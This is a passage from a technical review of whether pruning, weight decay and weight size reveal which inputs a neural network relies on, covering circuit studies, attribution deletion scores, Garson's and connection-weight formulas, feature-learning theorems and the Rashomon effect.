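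The evidence that pruned circuits are larger is weaker than the evidence that they are no smaller. Vision transformers contain normalisation steps that rescale signals to a standard size. When most nodes are fixed at their averages, these steps amplify the remaining signals, so a few nodes can stand in for many. Zhang limited this amplification. Without the limit, the pruned circuits looked smaller than the original ones, although the difference was within the margin of error. When Zhang replaced the unused nodes with their values on another image instead of their averages, the pruned circuits were still larger at 70% pruning, but there was no clear difference at 90%.

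These circuits do not show which pixels the network uses, because their nodes all lie inside the blocks, after the layer that reads the pixels. Scattered pruning is also unlikely to disconnect a pixel. In this network, each position within a patch feeds 768 internal signals. If pruning removed 90% of the weights at random, the chance that a given position would lose all 768 connections is about 1 in 10³⁵. The study is therefore strong evidence against expecting pruning to make decisions simpler, but it does not test whether deleted groups of weights reveal unused inputs.

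### Why a fragile network's maps score well

Attribution scores can mislead because of how the network responds to missing pixels, however good the map is. The deletion test removes pixels in the order the map ranks them and records the network's confidence in its original answer. The score is the area under the resulting curve, and lower is supposed to be better because removing important pixels should reduce confidence quickly. But if a network starts at 90% confidence and drops to near zero once any twentieth of the pixels is missing, every deletion order, including a random one, gives an area of about 0.05.

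Zhang's pruned networks behaved much like this. The deletion score fell from 0.216 in the original network to 0.084 at 90% pruning, which would normally mean much better maps. But it also fell from 0.394 to 0.093 when pixels were deleted in random order, so the maps' advantage over a random order shrank from 0.18 to 0.01. Dividing each score by the network's starting confidence does not solve the problem, because the adjusted score still appears to improve, from 0.265 to 0.131. The pruned networks were also fragile internally. When a random tenth of the nodes were fixed at their averages, the original kept 76% of its accuracy, the 70%-pruned network about half, and the 90%-pruned network almost none.

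At 90% pruning, the attribution map was almost useless for finding the pixels that most influenced the network's answer. This does not prove that the network used all pixels equally, because the attribution method may simply fail on heavily pruned networks.

Zhang's random-order scores also help in judging the results of Suwal and colleagues, who report no random-order comparison. In Zhang's networks, the score stayed nearly the same through 50% pruning (0.389, against 0.385 for the dense control) but fell to 0.317 at 70%. If ResNet-18 behaves similarly, fragility may explain some of the good results for integrated gradients at 70%, but it cannot easily explain the improvement in vanilla gradients at 20%.

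### Networks trained with few weights from the start

The best reply to the opposing view comes from networks that are sparse during training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. This is magnitude pruning applied throughout training, so the model has to learn its task with few connections. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

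They then tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens (word fragments or symbols that the model reads as single units). For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that could do it with all other nodes fixed at their average values. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in a dense model that predicted its training data equally well.

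That ratio should be treated with caution because a sparse model has fewer connections everywhere. Counting connections favoured Zhang's pruned networks for the same reason. The individual circuits are more convincing. One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, determines whether a string closes with a single or a double quotation mark. An early layer turns the opening mark into two signals, one for the presence of a quotation mark and one for its type. A later layer uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. A researcher can follow this path from an input token to the output, which none of the studies of pruned image classifiers comes close to allowing.

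A second circuit determines how many brackets are needed to close a list. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the preceding text, and closes two brackets if the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues predicted that this method would fail on long lists, because extra tokens dilute the average, and the full model, with nothing removed, did fail on them. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment could also cause an error. This is very good evidence about input use, because the researchers used the circuit to predict which changes to the input would change the answer, then tested those predictions.

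But sparse training gives little support to the claim that pruning, as engineers practise it, explains a network. Gao and colleagues estimate that their models need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power to train and run than dense models of similar ability. Current chips work fastest on solid blocks of numbers and gain little from scattered zeros. In these models sparsity aids explanation but reduces efficiency, so the two aims are distinct, much as the opposing view holds.

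Zhang suggests that training can organise a computation around sparsity, whereas pruning only removes weights from a computation that dense training has already organised. This is plausible but untested. The amount of sparsity could also explain the difference, since Zhang's networks kept 10% or 30% of their weights and the sparsest language models kept about 0.1%. Training a vision transformer from scratch with few weights would help to separate the two explanations.

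Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied single weights instead of circuits. They deleted one weight at a time and had a language model describe the passages where the deletion mattered. A description passed if it covered no more than half of the text, restoring the weight only in the passages it described undid at least 75% of the harm, and restoring the weight only elsewhere undid at most 25%. On new text, 15% and 9.6% of the non-zero weights in two sparse models had descriptions that passed reliably, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models.

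The descriptions refer to tokens, such as those near words like "called" and "shouted", so they give some information about which inputs make a weight matter. The contrast between 9.6% and 1.5% is especially useful because those two models have the same architecture. But even in the sparse models, at least 85% of the non-zero weights failed the test.

*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that may take less computation. It starts from an ordinary trained model and approximates a weight matrix W by the product of two sparse matrices, A and B. Each column of A, paired with the matching row of B, acts as a new unit that reads a few signals and writes to a few others. In GPT-2 and several Qwen models, circuits built from these units needed fewer active connections than circuits from other methods to match the original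 model equally well. Pruning deletes connections between existing units, whereas this method constructs better ones, which may be why it succeeds after training where pruning does not. However, the units usually read internal signals, so the method does not by itself select inputs.

### Do the small circuits show what the model does?

The main objection to this work on circuits is that the search may build a mechanism the full model does not use. The search looks for any set of nodes that gives the right answers once the others are frozen, but freezing nodes changes the conditions under which the rest operate. A circuit can therefore use an input that the full model ignores. This would happen if the search froze one of the two hidden units described earlier that cancel each other out.

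Zhang tested how far such a search can produce circuits for rules that the network does not follow. In the original vision transformer, Zhang searched for nodes that would assign images of an unrelated class to a chosen class. The resulting circuits did this with 92.9% accuracy on new images, using 19% of the nodes. When the images were relabelled at random, accuracy was only 52.5%, so there were limits to what the search could produce. Amplification of the surviving signals was another source of error. Circuits trained on the correct labels lost 22.6 points of accuracy when Zhang held the normalisation at its usual scale. In the main experiments, Zhang therefore trained circuits to match the network's own decisions and limited the amplification.

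The search by Gao and colleagues rewards correct answers, and their models normalise signals, so both problems could arise there. They checked that deleting a circuit's nodes from the otherwise intact model badly damages its performance. This shows that the nodes matter in the full model, but they might do a different job there than in the isolated circuit. Gao and colleagues accept that their circuits are not fully faithful by a stricter standard, which requires that the result stay the same when any node outside the circuit is set to any value it takes on real text. In early experiments, this standard was much harder to meet than one that fixes those nodes at their averages.

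The objection is weakest for the bracket circuit, because predictions based on it held in the unpruned model. The same trick also worked on dense models of similar ability, which suggests they count brackets in a similar way. Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with a way to translate between their internal signals. When they changed the sparse model's signal for quotation-mark type and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A second test of this kind had a weaker effect.

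It is harder to establish whether sparse and dense models generally share circuits. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and sparse versions of one model to predict the next step in simple logical proofs. The top ten attention heads (the parts that move information between tokens) overlapped heavily between the dense model and a version with 75% of its weights set to zero. But many heads had tied scores, and the overlap fell sharply when Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, so a claim that two models share a mechanism can depend on how ties are broken. Groups of connections overlapped little, sometimes hardly more than they would by chance.

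### Which inputs a network uses and how it uses them

Much of the disagreement goes away if one separates knowing which inputs a network uses from understanding how it uses them. If an input's weight group is empty, the network ignores that input, even if nobody can make sense of its hidden units. Zhang's finding that circuits do not shrink is strong evidence against the broader hope that removing weights will make a network's decisions easier to follow, but it is not evidence against using empty weight groups to identify ignored inputs.

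A small circuit does not show that the model ignores the remaining inputs either. In the quotation-mark task, the two versions of each example differ only in the opening mark, so the circuit explains how the model uses that token when everything else is the same. The circuit uses nine of the 41 connections between its four main components and the rest of the model. Other tokens could influence the answer through the other 32.

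## Does the size of a weight measure an input's influence?

If all of an input's weights are zero, the input cannot affect the network's output, but training usually leaves some weight on most inputs. Magnitude pruning, NeuroFS and the importance score of Zhang, Tao and Zhang rely on the size of the remaining weights, assuming that a larger weight means more influence. This is true of a linear network with no hidden layer if its inputs all have the same standard deviation, because each weight is then proportional to the change in output when its input moves by one standard deviation. In other networks, very different sets of weights can compute the same function, so size alone can be badly misleading.

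### Units, rescaling and cancellation

Suppose a linear network predicts lung capacity, and its output rises by 5 litres per metre of height and falls by 0.03 litres per year of age. With height in metres, the weight on height is 167 times as large as the weight on age. Changing the unit to millimetres reduces the weight on height to 0.005, a sixth the size of the weight on age, but the predictions don't change. If the standard deviations are 0.1 metres and 20 years, standardising both inputs gives weights of 0.5 for height and −0.6 for age, so age has slightly more influence.

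Weight decay does not solve this problem, and it also lets the choice of units affect what the network learns. For example, a network might have a single weight, λ = 0.1, and an input that should change the output by 1 for each standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 1, the trained weight is 0.909. If a larger unit reduces the standard deviation to 0.1, the weight is again 0.909, but a change of one standard deviation in the input changes the output by only 0.091. If a smaller unit raises the standard deviation to 10, the weight falls to 0.1, but a change of one standard deviation changes the output by 0.999.

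Standardising the inputs does not prevent the rescaling between ReLU layers described earlier. A network with one hidden unit per input can compute [x1]₊ + [x2]₊, where [z]₊ is the ReLU function, with every weight equal to 1. It can compute the same function if x1's unit instead has an incoming weight of 10 and an outgoing weight of 0.1. Judged by the first-layer weights, x1 then appears to matter ten times as much as x2, though the two are equally influential.

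Weight decay on both layers corrects this, because it pushes the incoming and outgoing weights towards equal size. With very small training steps, the difference between the squared incoming and outgoing weights shrinks in proportion to e^(−2λt). This difference takes about 46 time units to fall from 99.99 to 0.01 when λ = 0.1, and about 4,600 when λ = 0.001.

Large weights can also cancel each other out. Suppose hidden unit A computes 3x1 + x2 and hidden unit B computes 3x1 − x2, with no squashing function, and the output is A − B. The output is 2x2, which does not depend on x1, but x1's weight group is three times as long as x2's. Weight decay removes the two weights of 3 if training reaches the lowest penalised error, because setting them to zero lowers the penalty and leaves the output unchanged.

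| Problem | Standardised inputs | Weight decay on every layer |
|---|---|---|
| Change of units | Solve it | Does not solve it, and makes influence depend on the units |
| Rescaling between ReLU layers | No help | Corrects it gradually |
| Exact cancellation | No help | Removes it at the lowest penalised error |

### Garson's formula and connection weights

Two older formulas try to do better by following each input's weights through to the output. Kingston, Maier and Lambert, in *Understanding the Mechanisms Modelled by Artificial Neural Networks for Hydrological Prediction*, set out both. With Wₖⱼ for the weight from input j to hidden unit k, vₖ for that unit's outgoing weight and H for the number of hidden units, Garson's formula of 1991 is

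Gⱼ = (1/H) Σₖ ( |vₖWₖⱼ| / Σᵢ |vₖWₖᵢ| ).

This is the input's share of the absolute weight passing through each hidden unit, averaged over the units. The connection-weight formula keeps the signs and does not divide:

Cⱼ = Σₖ vₖWₖⱼ.

For the cancelling network, they give opposite answers.

| | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight into A (outgoing weight 1) | 3 | 1 |
| Weight into B (outgoing weight −1) | 3 | −1 |
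| Garson's score | 75% | 25% |
| Connection weight | 3 − 3 = 0 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

The connection weights measure each input's influence exactly here, because with no squashing function Cⱼ is the gradient of the output with respect to input j. Garson's formula, however, gives three quarters of the importance to an input that has no effect on the output. Kingston and colleagues object that opposite effects should reduce an input's importance, but the formula's absolute values make them add up.

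Garson's formula has another flaw. The outgoing weight vₖ appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels, and a hidden unit with almost no effect on the output counts as much as any other. If B's outgoing weight changes from −1 to −0.001, the network computes roughly 3x1 + x2, and the scores are still 75% and 25%, which are now right only by luck.

Rescaling weights between ReLU layers doesn't change the result of either formula. For example, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by ten and dividing its outgoing weight by ten leaves the products and the shares the same. But both results do change when an input is measured in different units and its weights are rescaled to match.

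The connection-weight formula fails once the hidden units are non-linear. If A and B use the ReLU function and the weights stay the same, the output is [3x1 + x2]₊ − [3x1 − x2]₊. With x2 = 0.5, the output is 1 when x1 is 1, 0.5 when x1 is 0, and 0 when x1 is −1, yet the connection weight for x1 is still zero. So x1 has no influence in the linear network and a lot in the ReLU network. Because both networks have the same weights, no formula that uses only the weights can be right about both.

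### How the formulas perform

Earlier comparisons in ecology had used field data, where nobody knows the true importance of the inputs. *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance* (Olden, Joy and Death, 2004) used simulated data with known relationships to check how well each method recovered the true ranking. The average similarity between the true and estimated rankings was 0.92 for connection weights and between 0.28 and 0.74 for the other methods. Connection weights were the only method that consistently ranked every input correctly, and Garson's method, then the most popular in ecology, did worst.

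This is strong evidence against Garson's method but weaker evidence for connection weights in general, because a simulation can only test the kinds of relationship its designers included. An input that works as a switch, like x1 above, would still score zero.

Kingston and colleagues report a network whose connection weights were a poor guide to its inputs' influence. They generated a time series in which each value depends on the values 1, 4 and 9 steps earlier, plus noise, and trained a network on the previous 15 values. With two hidden units, the connection weights for the three relevant inputs were 0.871, −1.344 and −0.987. Those for two irrelevant inputs, the values 12 and 13 steps back, were 3.498 and 3.530. Yet the network's output was almost indistinguishable from that of a network with only the three relevant inputs, and their errors were 0.542 and 0.544. Inputs with more than twice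 the influence of any relevant one would be very unlikely to change the output so little, so the connection weights probably overstated their influence.

They got much better results by adding a baseline. Following a procedure by Olden and Jackson, they shuffled the targets to destroy any real relationship with the inputs, then retrained the network many times to see how large the weights could get by chance. They kept an input only if its connection weight exceeded 95% of those it received with shuffled targets, then pruned the others and repeated the process. With two training algorithms, this left exactly the three relevant inputs, after four rounds with one and seven with the other.

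Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz (2022), in *NeuralSens*, criticise both formulas for using only the weights. They recommend calculating the gradient of the output with respect to each input at every data point, which also accounts for the squashing functions and the data. One of their summary scores, the square root of the average squared gradient, would detect the switch above. This score is still sensitive to units, so they advise normalising the inputs.

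They go too far in adding that all networks that predict accurately enough will have the same gradients, however they are trained. In the four-input example, the weights (2, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 2, 0) give nearly the same predictions, but the gradient for x1 is 2 in the first network and 0 in the second.

An input can also have large gradients but little influence on the output. In *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025) give a family of functions that includes cos(100x1)/10 + x2. The cosine term oscillates so quickly that the average squared gradient is about 50 for x1 and 1 for x2, but changing x1 moves the output by at most 0.2. A network that outputs only x2 is within 0.1 of this function everywhere, and its gradient for x1 is zero.

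People who maintain statistical software have given similar warnings. When the forum user rboire asked about ranking inputs by their share of the absolute first-layer weight, an employee of the software company SAS advised against it, because completely different sets of weights can produce the same model. A package on CRAN, the main archive of packages for the statistics language R, calculates both formulas. The package's documentation warns that Garson's method may mislead when signs differ, and advises against comparing connection weights between models.

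Garson's method is still in use. *Modeling the relationship between residents' happiness and human settlement quality* (Hu, Song and Peng, 2026) applies it to a network trained on 10,885 questionnaires from Wuhan, with 54 indicators of living conditions as inputs. Hu, Song and Peng conclude that two categories, comfort and safety, account for 43% of the model's variance, and they base policy advice on the scores. But Garson's scores are shares of absolute weight, not of variance. Categories with more indicators also tend to score higher, because each category's score is the sum of its indicators' scores. Safety, which has nine of the 54 indicators, scored 17.7%, and it would have scored 16.7% if every indicator had the same score.

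In *Aerosolized Quercetin-Loaded Chia Seed Polysaccharide Nanoparticles*, Hasan, Kassaee and colleagues (2026) used Garson's method more cautiously, alongside a shuffling test on held-out data. This design is better because the shuffling test measures influence directly, although with only 11 held-out formulations its results must be noisy.

### Does weight decay improve the rankings?

If weight decay removes cancelling weights and corrects rescaling, input rankings based on a trained network should improve when training includes it. *Influence of Weight-Decay Training in Input Selection Methods* (Fernández-Redondo and Hernández-Espinosa, 2000) tested this with 16 ranking methods on seven classification problems. Some methods used weight size, some used gradients, and others measured how much performance fell when an input was fixed at a set value.

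For each problem, they scaled every input to between 0 and 1, because the range affects the final weights, and added a useless random input. They trained ten networks with weight decay and ten without, and averaged each method's scores over each group of ten. They then removed inputs one at a time in order of rank, trained at least ten new networks on each remaining set, and recorded which set gave the highest accuracy. When accuracies were indistinguishable, they chose the smaller set.

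Fernández-Redondo and Hernández-Espinosa's results cover 110 combinations of method and problem. Weight decay improved the outcome in 43, worsened it in 43 and made no difference in 24. It clearly helped three of the five weakest methods and clearly harmed four of the seven best. They therefore advise against using it for this purpose, especially since the user also has to choose its strength.

The same comparison gives some support for using weight size to measure influence. Without weight decay, the two methods based directly on weight size ranked second and third of the 16, ahead of every method based on gradients. The only method that did better works by fixing inputs at a set value, but another method of that type came last. However, the experiment tested whether new networks predicted well from the chosen inputs, which is closer to testing whether an input is needed than how much it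 influences a network's output. The comparison also includes no count of how often each method ranked the random input last.

Without weight decay, one of the two weight-size methods gave different results from four of the gradient methods on all seven problems. With weight decay, it matched all four on six of the seven problems, both in accuracy and in the number of inputs kept. Weight decay most likely made weight size and gradients agree more closely, although the resulting rankings were no better for selecting inputs.

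### The Neural Feature Ansatz

A more recent conjecture, the Neural Feature Ansatz, describes such a link between weights and gradients. ("Ansatz" is a mathematician's word for an educated guess about the form of an answer.) Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed that training makes the matrix W₁ᵀW₁, where W₁ is the first weight matrix, proportional to the average gradient outer product, or AGOP:

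AGOP = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ.

Here ∇f(xᵢ) is the list of gradients for example i, and the average is over n training examples. The jth diagonal entry is the squared length of input j's weight group in W₁ᵀW₁ and the average squared gradient for input j in the AGOP. If the two matrices are proportional, ranking inputs by the length of their weight groups gives the same order as ranking them by their average squared gradients.

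Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers on 121 classification tasks and found a median correlation above 0.85 between the two matrices. They started the first layer near zero and subtracted the starting weights before comparing, so that large starting weights would not hide what the network had learned. The correlation would therefore be lower for the raw weights of an ordinary network.

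Their most persuasive example is a network that detects lipstick in photographs of faces with 90.79% accuracy. The diagonal of W₁ᵀW₁ unexpectedly highlighted the eyes. Replacing the lips in every test image with those of one person reduced accuracy by only 3.66%, while replacing the eyes reduced it by 27.22%, to slightly above chance. They used the AGOP to choose which eye pixels to replace, so the comparison favours the eyes somewhat. Even so, the test confirmed that the network relies heavily on the eyes, as the diagonal had suggested.

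### When weight decay makes the link exact

In later versions of the conjecture, W₁ᵀW₁ is proportional to a power of the AGOP. Tansley and colleagues proved one of these versions for deep linear networks, which multiply the inputs by L weight matrices in turn and have no squashing functions. These networks can compute only linear functions, but their weights change during training in much the same way as those of a deeper non-linear network.

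The proof depends on balance between neighbouring layers. Layers l and l + 1 are balanced if WₗWₗᵀ = Wₗ₊₁ᵀWₗ₊₁, which means the weights entering the hidden units between them match the weights leaving. When training takes very small steps, the prediction error changes both sides of this equation by the same amount, so any initial difference between them persists. Adding weight decay of strength λ shrinks both sides at the rate 2λ, so the difference falls in proportion to e^(−2λt), where t is training time.

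In a linear network the gradient is the same at every example, and the AGOP is

W₁ᵀ ⋯ W_Lᵀ W_L ⋯ W₁.

If the layers are balanced, the W_LᵀW_L in the middle of the product equals W_(L−1)W_(L−1)ᵀ. Substituting this turns the middle into (W_(L−1)ᵀW_(L−1))². Repeating the substitution down to the first layer turns the whole product into (W₁ᵀW₁)^L, so W₁ᵀW₁ is exactly the AGOP to the power 1/L. If the layers start out unbalanced, weight decay shrinks the gap between the AGOP and (W₁ᵀW₁)^L in proportion to e^(−2λt).

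This theorem is the best theoretical support for reading influence from weight size. If the network has one output, β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …, the theorem implies that the length of each input's weight group is proportional to |βⱼ| at any depth. When the inputs are standardised, |βⱼ| is exactly the input's influence.

Convergence can be slow. With λ = 0.01, the imbalance takes about 230 time units to fall to a hundredth of its starting value. For W₁ᵀW₁ itself, the gap is only guaranteed to shrink in proportion to e^(−2λt/L), which for five layers means about 1,150 units for the same reduction. In experiments, Tansley and colleagues also found that deeper networks took longer to align. In one five-layer network, the similarity between the two matrices rose from 0.915 before training to 1.000 afterwards, so a high similarity alone is weak evidence that training has aligned them.

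The link can fail in non-linear networks, as Tansley and colleagues show with the target [x1]₊ + [x2]₊. Suppose all four combinations of signs for x1 and x2 are equally likely. If every non-zero weight is 1, W₁ᵀW₁ has 1s on its diagonal and 0s elsewhere. The AGOP has ½ on its diagonal, because each gradient is 1 half the time, and ¼ elsewhere, because both gradients are 1 a quarter of the time. No power of the AGOP is proportional to W₁ᵀW₁, even though the network computes the target perfectly.

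This counterexample is not a problem for ranking inputs, however, because the mismatch is entirely off the diagonal and x1 and x2 rank equally in both matrices. The lopsided version of the same network, with weights of 10 and 0.1 on x1's unit, is a much bigger problem, because x1 ranks far above x2 by first-layer weights.

Tansley and colleagues also add a third hidden unit, with incoming weights of 1 from both inputs and an outgoing weight of zero. The unit doesn't affect the output, but W₁ᵀW₁ now has 2s on the diagonal and 1s elsewhere, so it is exactly proportional to the AGOP. This proportionality can therefore depend on an idle unit, which weight decay would remove.

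Even after weight decay has balanced the layers, the ratio between two inputs' weights can differ from the ratio between their effects. To compute 4[x1]₊ + [x2]₊ at the lowest penalty, a network gives x1's hidden unit incoming and outgoing weights of 2, and x2's unit incoming and outgoing weights of 1. The first-layer weights differ by a factor of two, though x1 has four times the effect. In a linear network computing 4x1 + x2, the inputs can share a hidden unit, and their first-layer weight groups differ in size by the correct factor of four.

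### What must hold when training with weight decay converges

Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, replace the conjecture with a result that they derive from the end of training. Let G be the gradient of the average prediction error with respect to W₁. When training with weight decay has converged, the pull of the error exactly offsets the pull of the penalty, so λW₁ + G = 0. Multiplying by W₁ᵀ and applying the chain rule gives

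W₁ᵀW₁ = −(1/(nλ)) Σᵢ (∇ₓℓᵢ) xᵢᵀ,

where ℓᵢ is the error on example i and ∇ₓℓᵢ is its gradient with respect to the inputs. This holds for non-linear networks too, and there is no power to choose.

The diagonal has a simple meaning. For input j it gives

λ‖wⱼ‖² = −(1/n) Σᵢ xᵢⱼ ∂ℓᵢ/∂xᵢⱼ,

and the right-hand side is the rate at which the average error rises as one starts to shrink input j towards zero. So at convergence the squared length of a weight group does measure a kind of influence exactly. In the four-input example, with x3 an exact copy of x1 and λ = 0.1, the weights were 0.952, 0.909, 0.952 and 0. The corresponding rates are 0.0907, 0.0826, 0.0907 and 0, so shrinking x1 by 1% raises the error by about 0.0009.

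But shrinking a weight slightly can have a very different effect from removing the input. In the earlier example with units, the weight was 0.909 when the input's standard deviation was 1 and 0.1 when it was 10. The rates at which the error rises as the weight shrinks are 0.083 and 0.001, about an eightyfold difference. Yet fixing the input at its mean raises the error by about 0.5 in both cases. With the smaller unit, the penalty barely shrinks the weight from its unpenalised value, so the network fits the target almost perfectly and a small change in the weight hardly affects the error. The theorem is correct, but it concerns a less useful kind of influence than the one an ablation test measures.

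Boix-Adsera and colleagues also constructed a case in which the large weights and large average gradients belong to different inputs. The target is 0.02·x1x2 + x3x4, and all but about one in 100,000 examples are the point x1 = x2 = 1, x3 = x4 = 0. The gradients for x3 and x4 are zero at that point, so the average squared gradients are larger for x1 and x2. The weights are larger for x3 and x4 because the rare examples require a much larger coefficient on x3x4. The similarity between W₁ᵀW₁ and the AGOP was below 0.068 (1 is perfect agreement), while the similarity between the two sides of the new formula was 0.994.

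Small changes to x3 or x4 do nothing on almost all the data, but on the rare examples these inputs have by far the larger effect. The right ranking therefore depends on whether one asks about typical data or about everything the network can do, as in the earlier dispute over realistic and possible data.

In ordinary networks the two approaches agree more often. On networks trained to recognise digits and small photographs, both matrices correlated with the weights, and the new formula's correlation was generally stronger. But that correlation was low for most of training and rose sharply only near the end. If early stopping ends training before that rise, the network may not satisfy the formula, so early stopping can undermine the property that makes weights informative under weight decay.

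### Networks with normalisation layers

Many image classifiers use batch normalisation, which rescales each hidden unit's signal to a standard mean and spread over a small batch of examples. If the rescaling comes directly after a weight matrix, multiplying all of a unit's incoming weights by ten does not change the network's output, even if the unit's outgoing weights stay the same. Weight decay can then shrink the incoming weights without limiting what the network can compute.

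Weight decay still improves accuracy, and *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) investigated why. In a normalised layer, only the direction of the weights matters, and a training step turns that direction further when the weights are small. The speed of this turning, called the effective learning rate, is roughly proportional to the ordinary learning rate divided by the squared length of the weights. Without weight decay, the weights grew and the effective learning rate fell tenfold over the first 50 passes through the data. With weight decay, it stayed fairly constant between planned reductions.

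To test whether weight decay helps by changing how fast a network learns, Zhang and colleagues trained a network without it but rescaled the weights after every pass to match the lengths in a network trained with it. Each rescaling left the network's predictions unchanged and affected only how fast it learned afterwards. This closed almost the whole gap in accuracy between training with and without weight decay. On CIFAR-100, weight decay had raised the accuracy of ResNet32 from 73.6% to 77.7%, so most of that improvement did not come from penalising unnecessary weights.

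If batch normalisation follows the first layer, the theorem of Boix-Adsera and colleagues no longer helps either. The prediction error does not change with the length of a unit's incoming weights, so it cannot offset the penalty, which shrinks them, and the two can balance exactly only if the weights are zero. In practice, the length depends on how the learning rate and the noise in training offset this shrinkage. One can still compare two inputs' weights into the same hidden unit, but the length of an input's whole weight group combines weights into units with arbitrary scales.

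## Do the surviving inputs tell us about the original network?

Suppose someone uses ablation tests instead of weight sizes and correctly finds which inputs a simplified network uses. The original network may still have used different ones, whether it is the network before pruning or one trained without the penalty or early stop. The argument for this has three steps:

1. Simplifying a network changes its weights, and the usual methods aim only to keep the error low.
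2. Networks with nearly the same error can depend on different inputs.
3. A simplified network can therefore be as accurate as the original and depend on different inputs.

Simplification changes the weights, but the data determine whether networks with the same error can depend on different inputs. Dependence is a property of the function a network computes, so two networks that give the same output for every possible input depend on exactly the same inputs, whatever their weights. The objection that a simplified network may use different inputs from the original is therefore weak when the inputs vary freely and both networks have learned the true function, as in the theorems of Dinh and Ho. It is much stronger when inputs are redundant, because networks can then agree on all realistic data and differ elsewhere. It also applies when the original network has fitted noise, because simplification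 may remove noise inputs that the original used, even if this improves the predictions.

### Different answers for the same four inputs

The table shows the results for the target x1 + x2 + x3. The original network has weights (1, 1, 1, 0). In the ablation and pruning rows, x3 has a correlation of 0.99 with x1. In the other rows, x3 is an exact copy of x1 and training starts from scratch.

| Method and what the numbers are | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 |
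|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablating the original: rise in error | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Optimal Brain Surgeon: weights after it removes x3 | 1.99 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight decay: weights | 0.952 | 0.909 | 0.952 | 0 |
| L1 penalty: one of many equally good solutions | 1.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Early stopping, diagonal network at time 10: weights | 0.998 | 0.022 | 0.998 | 0.000001 |

Every method gives the noise input x4 a weight of zero or almost zero. The results for x3 differ between methods, and early stopping barely detects x2, which no other input can replace. Ablating x3 in the original network raises the error by 0.5, yet Optimal Brain Surgeon can remove x3 with an increase of only 0.01 by adjusting the remaining weights so that x1 replaces it.

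Someone who sees only that x1 and x2 survived cannot work out how much the original network relied on x3. If the original weights had been (1.2, 1, 0.8, 0) or (1.9, 1, 0.1, 0), Optimal Brain Surgeon would also have removed x3 and ended with almost the same network. Yet x3 carried 40% of the combined weight on x1 and x3 in the first case and 5% in the second.

The survival of x1 is better evidence. When two inputs are near copies and both have positive weights, Optimal Brain Surgeon removes the one with the smaller weight, so x1 survives only if the original network depended on it at least as much as on x3. Magnitude pruning doesn't guarantee this in networks with hidden units, because it can delete an input whose first-layer weights are small but whose hidden unit has a large outgoing weight. Retraining may then make the network rely on a near copy that had no influence before.

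### Why the selection changes from run to run

When two inputs, x1 and x3, are exact copies, the way the network divides the weight between them depends on its starting weights. If those are random, each input ends up with the larger weight in about half of training runs, and pruning then keeps whichever input has the larger weight.

Repeating the training exposes this, but counting how often each input survives can lead to a new mistake. Over many runs, x1 and x3 each survive about 50% of the time, so a researcher who keeps only inputs that survive in at least 60% of runs would probably discard both. The error would then rise by 2, four times as much as from losing x2. It is safer to count how often at least one member of a redundant group survives. Here, x1 or x3 survives in every run.

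The sample of data has a similar effect. Suppose the correlation is again 0.99, the target includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the weights are fitted by least squares to 100 examples. The standard error of w1 + w3 is then about 0.1, but that of w1 − w3 is about 1.4. The data therefore determine the total weight of 2 quite precisely but provide almost no information about how it is divided between the two inputs. A new sample could easily change which input has the larger weight. Reducing the standard error of the difference to 0.1 would take about 20,000 examples.

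This is probably also why the selected inputs varied in the radar study by Alam and colleagues and in the liver cancer data of Suwa and colleagues.

### Equally accurate networks that rely on different inputs

Researchers call this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. A Rashomon set contains all the models of a given type whose error is within a chosen tolerance of the best model's. Nobody can list the whole set for a neural network, so experimenters train many networks and keep those that are nearly as accurate as the best one.

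In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks. Within each pool they varied the starting weights, the order of the training examples, the pattern of dropout (which switches off random hidden units during training), or all three. They then paired near-best networks that gave the same answer for the same example and compared the inputs that attribution maps ranked highest.

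On three datasets of numerical measurements, the networks' top-ranked inputs generally overlapped least when the starting weights were changed. On two image datasets, the source of randomness mattered less. Changing the starting weights also tended to give fewer near-best networks than other changes, so the number of near-best networks does not reliably indicate how much they differ. All the networks were trained with dropout and mild weight decay, which evidently did not make them rely on the same inputs.

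Apicella and colleagues warn that a difference between attribution maps does not prove that two networks work differently. Comparing the networks' ordinary predictions is also unlikely to show whether they do. *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (2023) describes pools of 100 networks that differed only in their starting weights, and most had similar accuracy and almost indistinguishable output probabilities.

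Changing the inputs reveals more. *Revisiting Rashomon* (2021) reports stress tests on groups of models that had near-identical test performance and mostly differed only in their starting weights. Their stress-test results varied much more than their test performance, sometimes by an order of magnitude. The random seed substantially affected how sensitive medical imaging models were to camera type and how sensitive language models were to information about gender. These tests measure influence directly, but they do not isolate single inputs, because changing the camera alters many pixels at once.

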